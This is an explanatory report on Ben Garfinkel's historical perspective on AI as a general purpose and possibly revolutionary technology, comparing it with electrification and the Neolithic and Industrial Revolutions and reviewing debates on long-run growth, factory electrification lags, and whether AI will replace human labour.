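# Garfinkel's historical perspective on AI as a revolutionary technology like agriculture or industry

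## Garfinkel's chapter and the claim that AI is a general purpose technology

Ben Garfinkel's *The impact of artificial intelligence: A historical perspective* (2023) is a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024), a collection of 49 essays on how societies might steer the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Garfinkel draws on the history of earlier technologies to consider the effects of AI. He argues that AI is becoming a general purpose technology, one adopted across most of an economy, like electricity or the digital computer. Such technologies change a great deal, but slowly. If AI goes on to replace human labour in most domains, he argues, the closest precedents are the Neolithic Revolution, in which people turned from foraging to farming from roughly 12,000 years ago, and the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the late eighteenth century.

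Garfinkel is executive director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), according to its *Team* page. The centre began as a programme at the University of Oxford, and he was already working on the chapter when the programme was about a year old. In Monrad and Stehlík's *An Interview with Ben Garfinkel, Governance of AI Program Researcher*, he described it as an attempt to place the impact of AI in a historical context. He wanted to know whether analogies with electricity, computers and the inventions of the Industrial Revolution have any implications for how people think about AI. Citations give the chapter dates from 2022 to 2024. It went online in 2022, and the publisher released the whole handbook as an e-book in April 2024 and in hardback that October.

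The argument in the chapter's abstract runs as follows:

1. AI is beginning to emerge as a general purpose technology.
2. General purpose technologies typically lead to broad economic, military and political change.
3. That change typically comes very gradually and in a staggered way, because various frictions and barriers hold it up.
4. AI could also be a revolutionary technology, if it ultimately takes over human labour in most domains.
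5. In that case it would probably set off a period of unusually profound change, with the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions as its closest analogues.

Step 4 is a conditional claim. Garfinkel does not predict that AI will replace most human labour, and the abstract gives no date or probability for it. A reader could accept step 5 and still think that the condition will never be met. In the interview Garfinkel said that a decent portion of machine learning researchers gave at least non-negligible odds to machines that can do everything people can within our lifetimes, and he called the true likelihood "extremely controversial". The conditional claim also doesn't depend on the claim about gradual change. AI might spread as slowly as electricity did and still eventually replace most labour, or it might spread quickly and never get that far.

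### What counts as a general purpose technology

The standard definition comes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who set out three criteria in 1995. As *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) restates them, a general purpose technology is pervasive, has an inherent potential for technical improvement, and gives rise to "innovational complementarities". *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that last term to mean that when the technology improves, research and development in the industries that use it becomes more productive. For example, a better electric motor makes it worthwhile to design a new machine tool around it, and buyers of the new tool then want better motors. Economists use this loop to explain why a single technology can raise growth across an economy. It also means that much of the benefit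 comes only after complementary inventions have been made.

The criteria exclude some technologies. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) gives the example of aircraft, which have improved continually and prompted many related inventions, but whose engines have a limited range of uses. Armies were computerised, but there is no comparable word for the effect of aircraft engines on them. However, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022), the opening chapter of the Oxford handbook, lists aviation among the general purpose technologies, alongside printing, steam engines, railways, electricity, motor vehicles and computers. Dafoe has classified aviation both ways, so whether a technology is "pervasive" is partly a matter of judgement.

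Most writers agree that AI is, or is likely to be, a general purpose technology. *AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that AI meets all three criteria: it has applications in nearly every sector, its capabilities keep rising with computing power, algorithms and data, and it makes further inventions possible in fields from medicine to transport. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) is more cautious and calls AI a likely case. Dafoe goes further and thinks AI will plausibly be "the quintessential" general purpose technology, since it is at an early stage of development and its ceiling probably lies above human ability.

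*An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* is the exception. It rejects the whole framework as a description of AI, on the grounds that AI does not belong to any one sector with clear edges and that its pervasiveness is particularly hard to measure because engineers can embed it in almost any other technology. This is a fair objection for anyone who wants to count adopters, but it does little to weaken Garfinkel's first step. The measurement is hard because AI fits in nearly everywhere, which is roughly what Bresnahan and Trajtenberg meant by pervasive. The objection does show that the label is easy to apply early on, since two of the three criteria concern what other people eventually do with a technology, and nobody can fully verify that in its first decade. Garfinkel's wording, that AI is "beginning to emerge" as a general purpose technology, allows for this.

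### Revolutionary technology and "transformative AI"

A general purpose technology need not be revolutionary in Garfinkel's sense. He calls a technology revolutionary only if it sets off a period of change comparable to the coming of farming or industry. Electricity meets all of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criteria for a general purpose technology, but it is not revolutionary under his definition.

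Many writers on AI use a third term, "transformative AI", which can mean either. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) collected four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Holden Karnofsky's, from 2016, requires a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Michael Horowitz's, from 2018, is much less demanding and requires only that a system go beyond a narrow task while falling short of superintelligence. At the time, consulting firms and the White House were describing AI as already transforming business and American life. Two people can therefore agree that AI will be transformative even if one is thinking of a change like the light bulb and the other of one as large as the agricultural revolution.

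Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say that all the cases involve practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo, however determined, knowledgeable or well resourced. For example, getting rid of electricity today would very likely kill people on a catastrophic scale. They then distinguish three levels of change by breadth (how many parts of life it reaches) and extremity (how large it is for its time). The last column of the table below gives Garfinkel's nearest term for each level.

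| Level in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | Kind of irreversible change | Historical analogue | Nearest term in Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | None |
| Transformative | Across most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | General purpose technology |
| Radically transformative | As broad, and extreme enough to shift the main measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Revolutionary technology |

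The analogues in the top and middle rows are technologies, but those in the bottom row are two periods of history. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone notice this problem. They write that there is no consensus that any single technology has ever brought about radical change alone, and that clusters of technologies seem to have done so together with other social factors. Later in the paper, they say that one critical technology did at least start each revolution, with plant domestication starting the agricultural one and steam power the industrial one. These two statements are barely compatible, and the same tension affects the idea of a revolutionary technology, which assumes that historians can credit an upheaval to a technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone offer a partial solution for AI, which is arguably less a single technology than a method that produces a cluster of them, including language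 processing, computer vision and robotic learning.

Steam and electricity are both textbook general purpose technologies, but only steam accompanied a transformation comparable to the rise of agriculture. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open why, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criteria would not have separated the two in advance. This is presumably why Garfinkel's stronger claim needs a further condition, that AI replaces human labour in most domains. People could go on working much as before, with better tools, if a technology were only widely used, steadily improving and a source of further inventions, but not if it replaced their labour in most domains.

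### Why the effects come late

Economists usually explain the delay using the example of American factories. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan independently invented usable light bulbs in the late 1870s. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881 and was selling electricity within a year, and the first electric motors were driving manufacturing machinery a year after that. By 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive power in American factories. Devine (1983) calculates that steam engines provided around 80%.

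The layout of the factories accounts for much of this. A steam-powered factory had one engine, which turned a steel shaft running the length of the building, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to the machines. According to History News Network's summary of a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, this design led owners to stack their factories on many floors around the engine, and meant that the belts all ran at the same speed. An owner who replaced the engine with one large electric motor kept the shaft, the belts and the stacked floors, and so gained little.

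The larger gains came from putting a separate motor on each machine, known as unit drive. Each machine could then run at its own speed, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around a shaft. But unit drive depended on advances in machine tools, as Ding and Dafoe point out, and it was fully worthwhile only in a building designed for it. Economists use the term complementary innovations for the inventions and reorganisations that a general purpose technology needs to deliver its benefits. Manufacturers that already had a sound steam engine and a paid-for building had good reason to delay these changes.

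The switch to electric power in factories came late but then happened quickly. Devine finds that electricity had replaced steam as the major source of motive power by 1920, and that by 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory, electric motors made up about 78% of capacity for driving machinery. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) traces a marked acceleration of productivity growth in US manufacturing after the First World War to a new type of factory, based on the electric dynamo (a generator), that saved on fixed capital and raised output per worker.

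The dates vary a little with the measure. Ding and Dafoe place the take-off in the 1920s, based on installed horsepower, the spread of unit drive and electricity's contribution to economic growth. Devine puts motors ahead of steam by the start of that decade. Either way, the wait was about forty years. It is harder to establish how much of the productivity surge electricity caused. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) points out that economists lack data on individual plants because the manuscript records of the Census of Manufacturing no longer exist. The study fills part of the gap with state reports on North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926.

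Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, examined the productivity record of steam, electricity, and information and communications technology, and found that all three had large effects, but only after a lag. The lag was substantial for steam and electricity. It was shorter for computers, but still long enough that Robert Solow joked in the 1980s that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

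Crafts's account complicates Garfinkel's scheme. In his account, the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", which raised the rate of technological progress in the long run, rather than rapid productivity growth in the short run. AI may do something similar because it can make research and development more productive, and Crafts thinks it could therefore underlie a fourth industrial revolution. This would be a second way for AI to bring about very large change, and it would require machines to be good at research but not to take over most human work.

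### Electricity in the armed forces

Garfinkel's second and third steps cover military as well as economic change. The best evidence on military change is Ding and Dafoe's study of how armies and navies adopted electricity, though it is not wholly independent of Garfinkel's work, since Dafoe founded GovAI and Ding sits on its board. Ding and Dafoe argue that a general purpose technology affects military power differently from a new weapon, because its effects are spread over many uses, arrive late, and come partly through the factories that supply the troops.

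Writers of the 1880s and 1890s foresaw engines that would deliver electric shocks on the battlefield and rays of destruction that would revolutionise war. Armed forces instead got searchlights, telephones, wireless telegraphy and electrical systems for aiming and firing guns. Even these took decades to spread. Early adopters had the key innovations in widespread use only just before the First World War, and others not until the interwar years or later. Institutional resistance caused some of the delay. The US Navy could have adopted radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Skilled workers were also scarce. An electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

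The effects were also uneven between countries, which is relevant to the word "staggered" in Garfinkel's abstract. Britain could draw on a strong civilian electrical industry, but Russia could not, although its military tried hard to sponsor research and train specialists. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, where the Germans took 100,000 prisoners, the Russian army had almost no working signal communications, and the Germans had access to its marching orders.

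Russia might have lagged simply because it was poorer and less well organised. Ding and Dafoe test this explanation by looking at submarines, which arrived in the same period but were not a general purpose technology. Russia came much closer to keeping up in submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric boats before the war and launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. General backwardness should have held back both technologies, so the comparison supports their view that the difference lay in the industrial base. However, it covers only two technologies, mostly in two countries, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case. The evidence that the effects were broad and slow is stronger than the evidence for their explanation of who gained.

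### Whether AI will be quicker

Ding and Dafoe conclude from this history that forecasts of AI transforming military power within ten to twenty years severely underestimate how long the change will take. They argue that forecasters tend to mistake rapid progress in a field for rapid adoption by its users. General purpose technologies are known for rapid progress but not for rapid adoption.

In his own chapter in the handbook, Dafoe instead expects AI to bring political and economic changes more quickly than most earlier general purpose technologies did. He bases this on the plausible pace of developments, which is close to the inference that he and Ding warn against. There are better reasons to expect faster change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that AI runs on existing information technologies, whereas electricity first required generating stations and wiring. The IMF article draws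 on the history of the computer and predicts that AI will affect productivity sooner than earlier general purpose technologies did, though it too says that firms will first need new kinds of organisation and new ways of working.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78% of drive capacity. AI could spread as widely in half the time, which would match Dafoe's expectation, and still take more than two decades.

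## What the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions changed, and whether they were sharp breaks

Electricity and computers changed how factories, offices and armies worked, but they did little to change the long-run pace of growth in the richest countries. The economist David Roodman (2020) notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that output per person in the United States has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year, even though both technologies arrived in that period. The Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions were more fundamental. They changed how people supported themselves, along with population, energy use, war, political order and living standards.

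### From foraging to farming to industry

In his interview with Monrad and Stehlík, Garfinkel said that people lived for a long time in groups of 30 or so, with almost no observable technological progress. Then, over a few thousand years, societies became larger and more sophisticated, fought bigger wars and developed steeper hierarchies, including slavery. In the discussion under his post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he said one reason for the difference was that groups that keep moving can't accumulate much capital, while farmers could clear land, acquire draft animals and improve their crops from one generation to the next.

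In farming societies, extra food mostly led to population growth. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, estimates the world's population at 4.5 million in 10,000 BC, about 580 million in the 1690s and 8.06 billion in 2023. The population therefore grew roughly 130-fold over almost twelve millennia of farming, then 14-fold in the next 330 years. Incomes hardly changed during the farming era. In the figures Roodman uses, world output per head was $467 in the year 1 and $566 in 1500, but more than $9,000 by 2019.

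Garfinkel told his interviewers that income per head, energy use, military capabilities and the share of people living in democracies all turned sharply upwards around the Industrial Revolution. In the discussion of his post he also listed what set the older farming economies apart:

- Agriculture made up most of the economy.
- Energy for production, and largely for transport, came from plants.
- Goods and news travelled at the speed of wind and animals.
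- Nearly everyone was poor, uneducated and largely unfree.
- Many modern financial, legal and political institutions did not exist.
- Hatred of commerce and disbelief in progress were much more common.
- Scientific research played virtually no part in growth.

Garfinkel thinks that limited energy placed "a kind of soft ceiling on growth" until coal and the means of transmitting energy removed it. Before fossil fuels, people could eat plants, feed them to animals or burn them. They also had wind and water power, but a waterwheel could drive only what stood next to it. But he also says that coal mattered little until the nineteenth century, and that growth had already picked up between 1500 and 1800. He attributes much of that earlier rise to wider trade and to American crops such as maize and potatoes, which grew on land unsuited to wheat or rice.

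### Growth as one accelerating curve

This account treats the revolutions as two separate events. If growth had been speeding up all along, "revolution" would only be a label for part of a curve. Economists who take this view usually start from one equation:

g = s·y^B

Here y is the size of the world's population or economy, g is its yearly growth rate, and s is a constant. The exponent B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size.

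- If B = 0, size makes no difference. Growth is exponential, and each doubling takes as long as the last.
- If B = 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years.
- If B is between 0 and 1, the same thing happens more slowly. At B = 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and the curve that starts with a 1,000-year doubling reaches infinity after about 3,400 years.

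Growth with B above 0 is called hyperbolic, and the date at which the curve becomes infinite is its singularity. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued, using population figures from one million BC onward, that B had been about 1 for most of human history. He reasoned that more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. He estimated B at 1.03 in one version of his analysis and 1.22 in another that stopped at 1960, before birth rates fell worldwide. On this theory the Industrial Revolution needs no special cause, because the growth rate had been rising with population since prehistory and eventually became high enough to transform life within a few generations.

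Nobody in this debate expects infinite output, and the best-known forecast from a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date has just failed. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and the margin of error was five and a half years either way. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. Von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

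### How good the early figures are

In his post, Garfinkel tested Kremer's claim against the idea of a phase transition, in which a barrier to growth fell, or a new feedback loop began, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Everyone agrees that growth was faster after 1800 than before 1500, but the two views differ on whether it had already been accelerating for thousands of years. Choosing between them therefore depends on pre-industrial evidence, for which the figures are least reliable.

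As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. Other datasets don't provide much of a check. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Kremer took most of his figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose work underlies most estimates of early world output, also drew heavily on the atlas for dates before 1500. Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman attributes this to authors copying and adjusting one another's numbers. One of the databases he consulted gives an uncertainty of 25% either way for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

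Garfinkel nevertheless fitted the growth equation to the population figures from 10,000 BC to 1700 and got a confidence interval for B of roughly -0.2 to 0.5. When he added later data points one by one, B was not clearly above zero until about 1750. He had good reason to leave out the industrial era at first, because the equation can only represent a single jump as a gradual acceleration. If there had been no growth at all before 1700 and steady growth of 2% a year afterwards, a regression on the whole period would still find B well above zero. Kremer's result for the full period therefore can't distinguish his theory from a phase transition.

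The regression is sensitive to how he treats the oldest data. If longer intervals get more weight, B is above zero for most of the period, though still below 1. Most of this effect comes from one data point, for 10,000 to 5000 BC, which roughly covers the first adoption of farming. Without it, B is again indistinguishable from zero until about the Industrial Revolution.

Garfinkel also looked at archaeological estimates, which infer population from the number of human remains, pieces of charcoal and other deposits dated to each period. Most of the graphs show a large, short burst of growth in a region, often around the time researchers think intensive farming began there, followed by a flat or falling population. That looks more like a series of local jumps than a steady acceleration. But he read these patterns off published graphs without doing any statistical analysis, and he put the chance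 that the data were almost totally uninformative at about one in three. He had also hoped to use genetic data, but he agreed that they probably could not help after a commenter pointed out that they measure effective population size, which can fall while the total population is rising quickly.

Garfinkel concluded that a one-off transition is "at least as consistent with the evidence" as a long hyperbolic trend, and that there is therefore less reason to expect a future growth explosion than people might think. His regression is evidence against Kremer's model, in which B = 1, because its interval for B runs from -0.2 to 0.5. It is much weaker evidence against a milder form of acceleration, because the interval includes both exponential growth (B = 0) and values such as B = 0.4, at which growth would still have accelerated throughout the farming era.

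### One trend or separate shifts

In his reply to Garfinkel's post, Roodman wrote that the important question is whether B is above 0, not whether it equals 1, because the equation produces a singularity for any positive B. That is true of this equation but not of all faster-than-exponential growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of size, growth speeds up forever without becoming infinite at any date.

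Roodman had made his own estimate from figures for world output since 10,000 BC. His model adds random shocks to the growth equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects everything that comes after it. He put B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and the median date of the singularity at 2047. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* implies a similar range for B, about 0.5 to 0.75. When Roodman moved all his figures down or up together by their stated uncertainty, B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. This is a limited check, because errors in opposite directions at neighbouring dates would distort growth rates more. His estimate also includes the industrial era, so it is open to Garfinkel's objection that one big jump would be enough to make B positive.

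Roodman reports that his model fits less well at two points. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, it gave a probability of about 0.1 to output as high as in 1820. Since 1960, growth has been slower than the model predicts. In his reply, he accepted that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic".

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended the continuous view more firmly, though he accepted Garfinkel's main criticism of the data. He gave an example of how correcting one number, the population estimate for the year 0, could remove the evidence that growth accelerated before industry. If population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate would imply 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. That is far too much, so growth must have accelerated. But if the estimate for the year 0 is too low, and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives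 100-fold growth over the earlier period, which is much more plausible.

Christiano thinks this only removes one data point, so the question depends on other considerations, which he thinks favour a continuous trend. A model with separate eras needs a growth rate for each era and a date for each change. With so many numbers to adjust, it should fit the past well even if it is wrong. He also argued that a model with three constant growth rates fits the figures after 1500 terribly, since growth kept rising for centuries. The period after 1500 is the only one for which Garfinkel considers the data at all reliable.

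Garfinkel answered that growth would also rise during a transition lasting a few hundred years, and that the arrival of American crops distorted the figures for those centuries. This defence is reasonable but makes the phase transition harder to test, because almost any curve after 1500 would be compatible with it. Yakovenko found something like a mixture of the two views. In that analysis, population grew exponentially until about 3000 BC and somewhat faster until 1700, when it switched to a much steeper hyperbolic curve until 2000. However, the figures before 1800 come from a database that draws on McEvedy and Jones, so the fit can't settle whether their numbers are reliable.

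The case for a phase transition relies more on history than on curve fitting. Garfinkel pointed out in a comment that most prominent economic historians favour it, and that the Industrial Revolution was extremely local. China was similarly advanced and had about 30 times as many people as Britain, but historians typically think it made negligible technological progress in the same period. If larger populations produce more ideas, China should have progressed faster. Christiano replied that over such long periods random fluctuations can last 500 years, so Britain's lead could be chance, and China might well have industrialised a few centuries later.

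Christiano also argued that Garfinkel's list of differences between farming and industrial economies weakens the case for a sudden break, because if seven separate things drive growth, growth should change smoothly unless something makes them all change together. Garfinkel said they did change within the same few centuries, and that some of them caused others. He cited the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that expanding trade raised English wages, and that high wages and cheap coal then made it profitable to invent machines that saved labour. Garfinkel admitted that such explanations are never fully satisfying. In the end he called the two views "at least comparably plausible", which is weaker than saying the revolutions were definitely sharp breaks.

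Global figures may never show how sharp the breaks were. The economic historian Anton Howes noted in the same discussion that an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would have had little effect on total output, because most of the economy was farming. A new way of producing things can therefore start abruptly in one place and still look gradual in the world total.

### Whether separate shifts would make another one less likely

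In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) treated the past accelerations as separate events and concluded that they give us more reason to expect another. He modelled world output over two million years as a series of growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. The table shows the version he prefers.

| Growth mode | Doubling time of world output | When it became dominant |
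|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The late date for industry reflects how gradual that transition was. Hanson's model allows a new mode either to replace the old one or to work alongside it. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, and in his results it took over sharply. Industry and agriculture helped each other, so the change was much slower. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories supplied farms with better tools. On this evidence the Neolithic Revolution was the sharper break, although it was sharp only relative to an economy that took 900 years to double.

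Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson calculated that if the next jump is of similar size, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and the change would probably come within a century. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he again expected the jump within a century or so. He wrote that the transition would take no more than five years and lead to an economy that doubles every month or faster.

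These numbers depend heavily on the choice of model. In another version of Hanson's analysis, which adds the modes together, the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years. The forecast also relies on only three earlier jumps, one of which comes from comparing early human economies with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and his model implied that doublings would keep getting faster, but the one that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

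Garfinkel accepts the general argument without the doubling times. In his answer to Roodman, he wrote that if the growth rate has jumped twice in human history, a simple estimate of the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50%. That is lower than a hyperbolic trend would suggest, but still high. Two jumps are a very small sample, and the estimate doesn't indicate when a third would come.

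### What the comparison needs

Garfinkel's conditional claim about AI that replaces most human labour does not depend on how this dispute is settled. It requires that the two revolutions changed how people produced things, along with much else, and that growth was far faster afterwards. Kremer, Roodman, Christiano and Hanson all accept that growth was far faster. If growth followed a smooth curve, the revolutions would be less distinct as events, but an industrial economy would still differ from a farming one in all the ways Garfinkel lists.

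The dispute matters more for forecasting. If growth follows one hyperbolic trend, the trend is a reason to expect another acceleration, whatever causes it. If growth instead rose because particular barriers fell, such as foragers' inability to accumulate capital or farmers' dependence on plants for energy, the trend gives no such reason. The case for a comparable change would then depend on whether the need for human labour is a barrier of the same kind.

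## Whether AI that replaces human labour would bring a comparable change

Garfinkel's conditional claim can fail in two ways. AI might never take over most human work, or it might do so and still change life less than farming and industry did. The report covers the second possibility first because it depends on how replacing human labour would affect an economy, regardless of when that happened.

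### Why replacing labour differs from mechanising it

For more than two centuries machines have taken over human tasks, but people have still had work to do. A power loom did the weaver's work, but it could not repair itself, keep accounts or sell cloth, and people moved into such jobs. Labour stayed scarce because nearly every product still needed some human work. As machines raised what each worker could produce, wages eventually rose too.

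The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, relies on this record in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025). It denies that AI is fundamentally unlike the technologies of the last two hundred years, which did not cause widespread job losses. But the record is reassuring only if people still have other work to move to, and ITIF accepts that it would be much less reassuring if AI were unique. Earlier machines mostly replaced muscle power and routine calculation, and workers moved to jobs that needed judgement and language. AI that replaced labour in most domains could do much of that work too.

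AI that replaces human labour could also let the workforce grow faster. Kremer's loop between food, people and ideas weakened when birth rates fell, so a larger economy no longer meant a larger workforce. If machines could do human work, a company could spend its profits on more of them, and the effective workforce would grow as fast as the economy could build and power machines. The need for human labour limits growth much as dependence on plants for energy did before coal. However, no economy has ever grown this way, and it would require machines to do nearly all the work, including making more machines.

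### How much depends on the word "most"

A small model shows how far "most" is from "all". It is an illustration and does not come from Garfinkel's chapter. Suppose that an economy's output, Y, depends on a very large number of equally important tasks, and that x_i is the amount of work going into task i:

Y = (∫ 1/x_i di)^(-1)

The integral adds up 1/x_i over all the tasks, which together have a weight of 1. A task that gets little work has a large 1/x_i, which lowers output, while a task with unlimited work adds nothing to the sum. At the start x_i = 1 for every task, so Y = 1.

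Now suppose machines supply unlimited work in 90% of the tasks. If the workers all stay where they are, the sum is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and output rises tenfold. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets ten times as much work, so the sum is 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.01, and output rises a hundredfold. The table shows the results for other shares of tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Output if workers stay | Output if all workers move |
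|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 times | 6.25 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | No labour ceiling | No labour ceiling |

Economists call the tasks that still need people bottlenecks, because they limit the output of everything that depends on them. Once AI can do these tasks too, output depends on energy, materials and computing power instead of the number of people.

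Wages change even more unevenly. When 90% of tasks are automated, human work in the remaining tasks is the only scarce input, and each person doing it earns a hundred times as much as before. People who stay in automated tasks earn nothing, since machines do the same work for free. When all tasks are automated, nobody can charge more for their work than it costs to run a machine that does the same job. Automating the last few tasks can therefore cut wages from very high levels, for everyone able to move into those tasks, to very low levels for anyone who lives by working.

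In the figures Roodman uses, world output per head rose roughly 16-fold between 1500 and 2019. In this model, automating 90% of tasks could match or exceed that increase, but automating 60% could not, although 60% is also "most". Garfinkel's condition is therefore enough for a change of this size only if "most" means a large majority, or if displaced workers can move easily to other work.

Whether the change would be comparable also depends on its speed. A hundredfold rise in output over 20 years would mean growth of about 26% a year. Over 270 years, it would mean 1.7% a year, the average growth of output per person in the United States since 1820. The slower rise would not count as a third revolution in growth, even if people's work at the end had nothing in common with their work at the start.

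### The case for slow change with people in control

The strongest case against expecting AI to replace labour comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they classed AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider both transformative and "normal", and rejected the view of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan described AI as transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution". He therefore accepts something close to Garfinkel's comparison, but not the condition that AI replaces human labour. He expects AI to transform work over decades and people to go on working.

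He divides the path from a new capability to its economic effects into four stages:

1. Researchers improve the underlying methods, such as language models.
2. Companies turn those methods into products, such as coding agents.
3. Early users learn what the products are good for.
4. Organisations, professions and laws adapt.

The fourth stage is the slowest. Narayanan thinks it takes decades and has not really begun, even in software, where people took up AI early. He expects AI agents to fail as "drop-in" replacements for employees, as electric motors did when factory owners simply replaced steam engines with them.

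Part of his case is that the usual figures for AI adoption measure the wrong thing. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, distinguish deployment, in which a company makes a capability available, from diffusion, in which people change how they work because of it. Deployment can now happen overnight. But almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. When OpenAI began choosing the model automatically, use rose sharply. This suggests that an awkward product was holding people back, which a company can fix much faster than a profession can reorganise itself.

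Narayanan's evidence on reliability supports his case better. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about 24 months and found that accuracy had improved much more than reliability, which rose by only five or ten percentage points. He gives the example of an agent that is 70% accurate. A firm can hand over the tasks it always gets right, but if it fails unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, someone has to check all its work.

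Narayanan compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who decides what the machine lifts and stays responsible for it. He points out that machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed more or less stable, partly because there is no limit to how much people might want translated. In an earlier talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, he predicted that most future tasks would consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it, and cited the Industrial Revolution as an earlier period when work changed almost completely.

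In terms of the model above, specification and control are the tasks that machines have not taken over. If everyone moved into them, output could rise enormously and labour would still be scarce. In the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe, what an economy produces could therefore change greatly, but the economy would still depend on workers.

The disagreement is then about why people would keep those tasks. Narayanan's first reason is that AI is much better at tasks whose results are easy to verify than at tasks that call for judgement or creativity. His second is that people should refuse to hand over control. He says a world in which AI systems owned companies and fired people would be dystopian even if the systems were aligned with human goals. He and Kapoor describe their thesis as "as much a prescription as a prediction".

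The first reason is an empirical claim that is hard to check. Narayanan says researchers don't yet have clear tests for creativity in AI, and he presents his explanation of why AI is less creative than people as hypotheses that still need evidence. If AI became good at creative work, people would keep doing it only where they chose to. The second reason is a prescription, and firms that ignored it might outcompete those that followed it, so it is a weak basis for a forecast. Narayanan acknowledges that keeping control will take difficult politics.

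### Whether AI could speed up its own effects

AI may be able to help with both invention and adoption, whereas electricity could not redesign a factory. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict "speed limits" apply to its progress. Several of the group's members co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years.

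*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), by the economist Martin Baily and three co-authors, distinguishes three kinds of technology. Some, like the light bulb, raise productivity while people are adopting them, after which growth returns to its old rate. General purpose technologies, like the dynamo, keep growth higher for longer because they prompt further inventions. Methods of invention, like the microscope, make research itself more productive. The paper finds that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. The IMF article also notes that general purpose technologies often bring a new method of invention, which was the essence of the Industrial Revolution in Crafts's account.

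If AI does work like a microscope, growth could speed up well before machines take over most jobs. But research has its own bottlenecks. Narayanan points out that clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. AI could increase the number of new treatments by putting many more promising drugs into trials at once, without doing much to shorten the wait for any one of them. Baily and his co-authors themselves expect integrating generative AI into the economy to take a long time.

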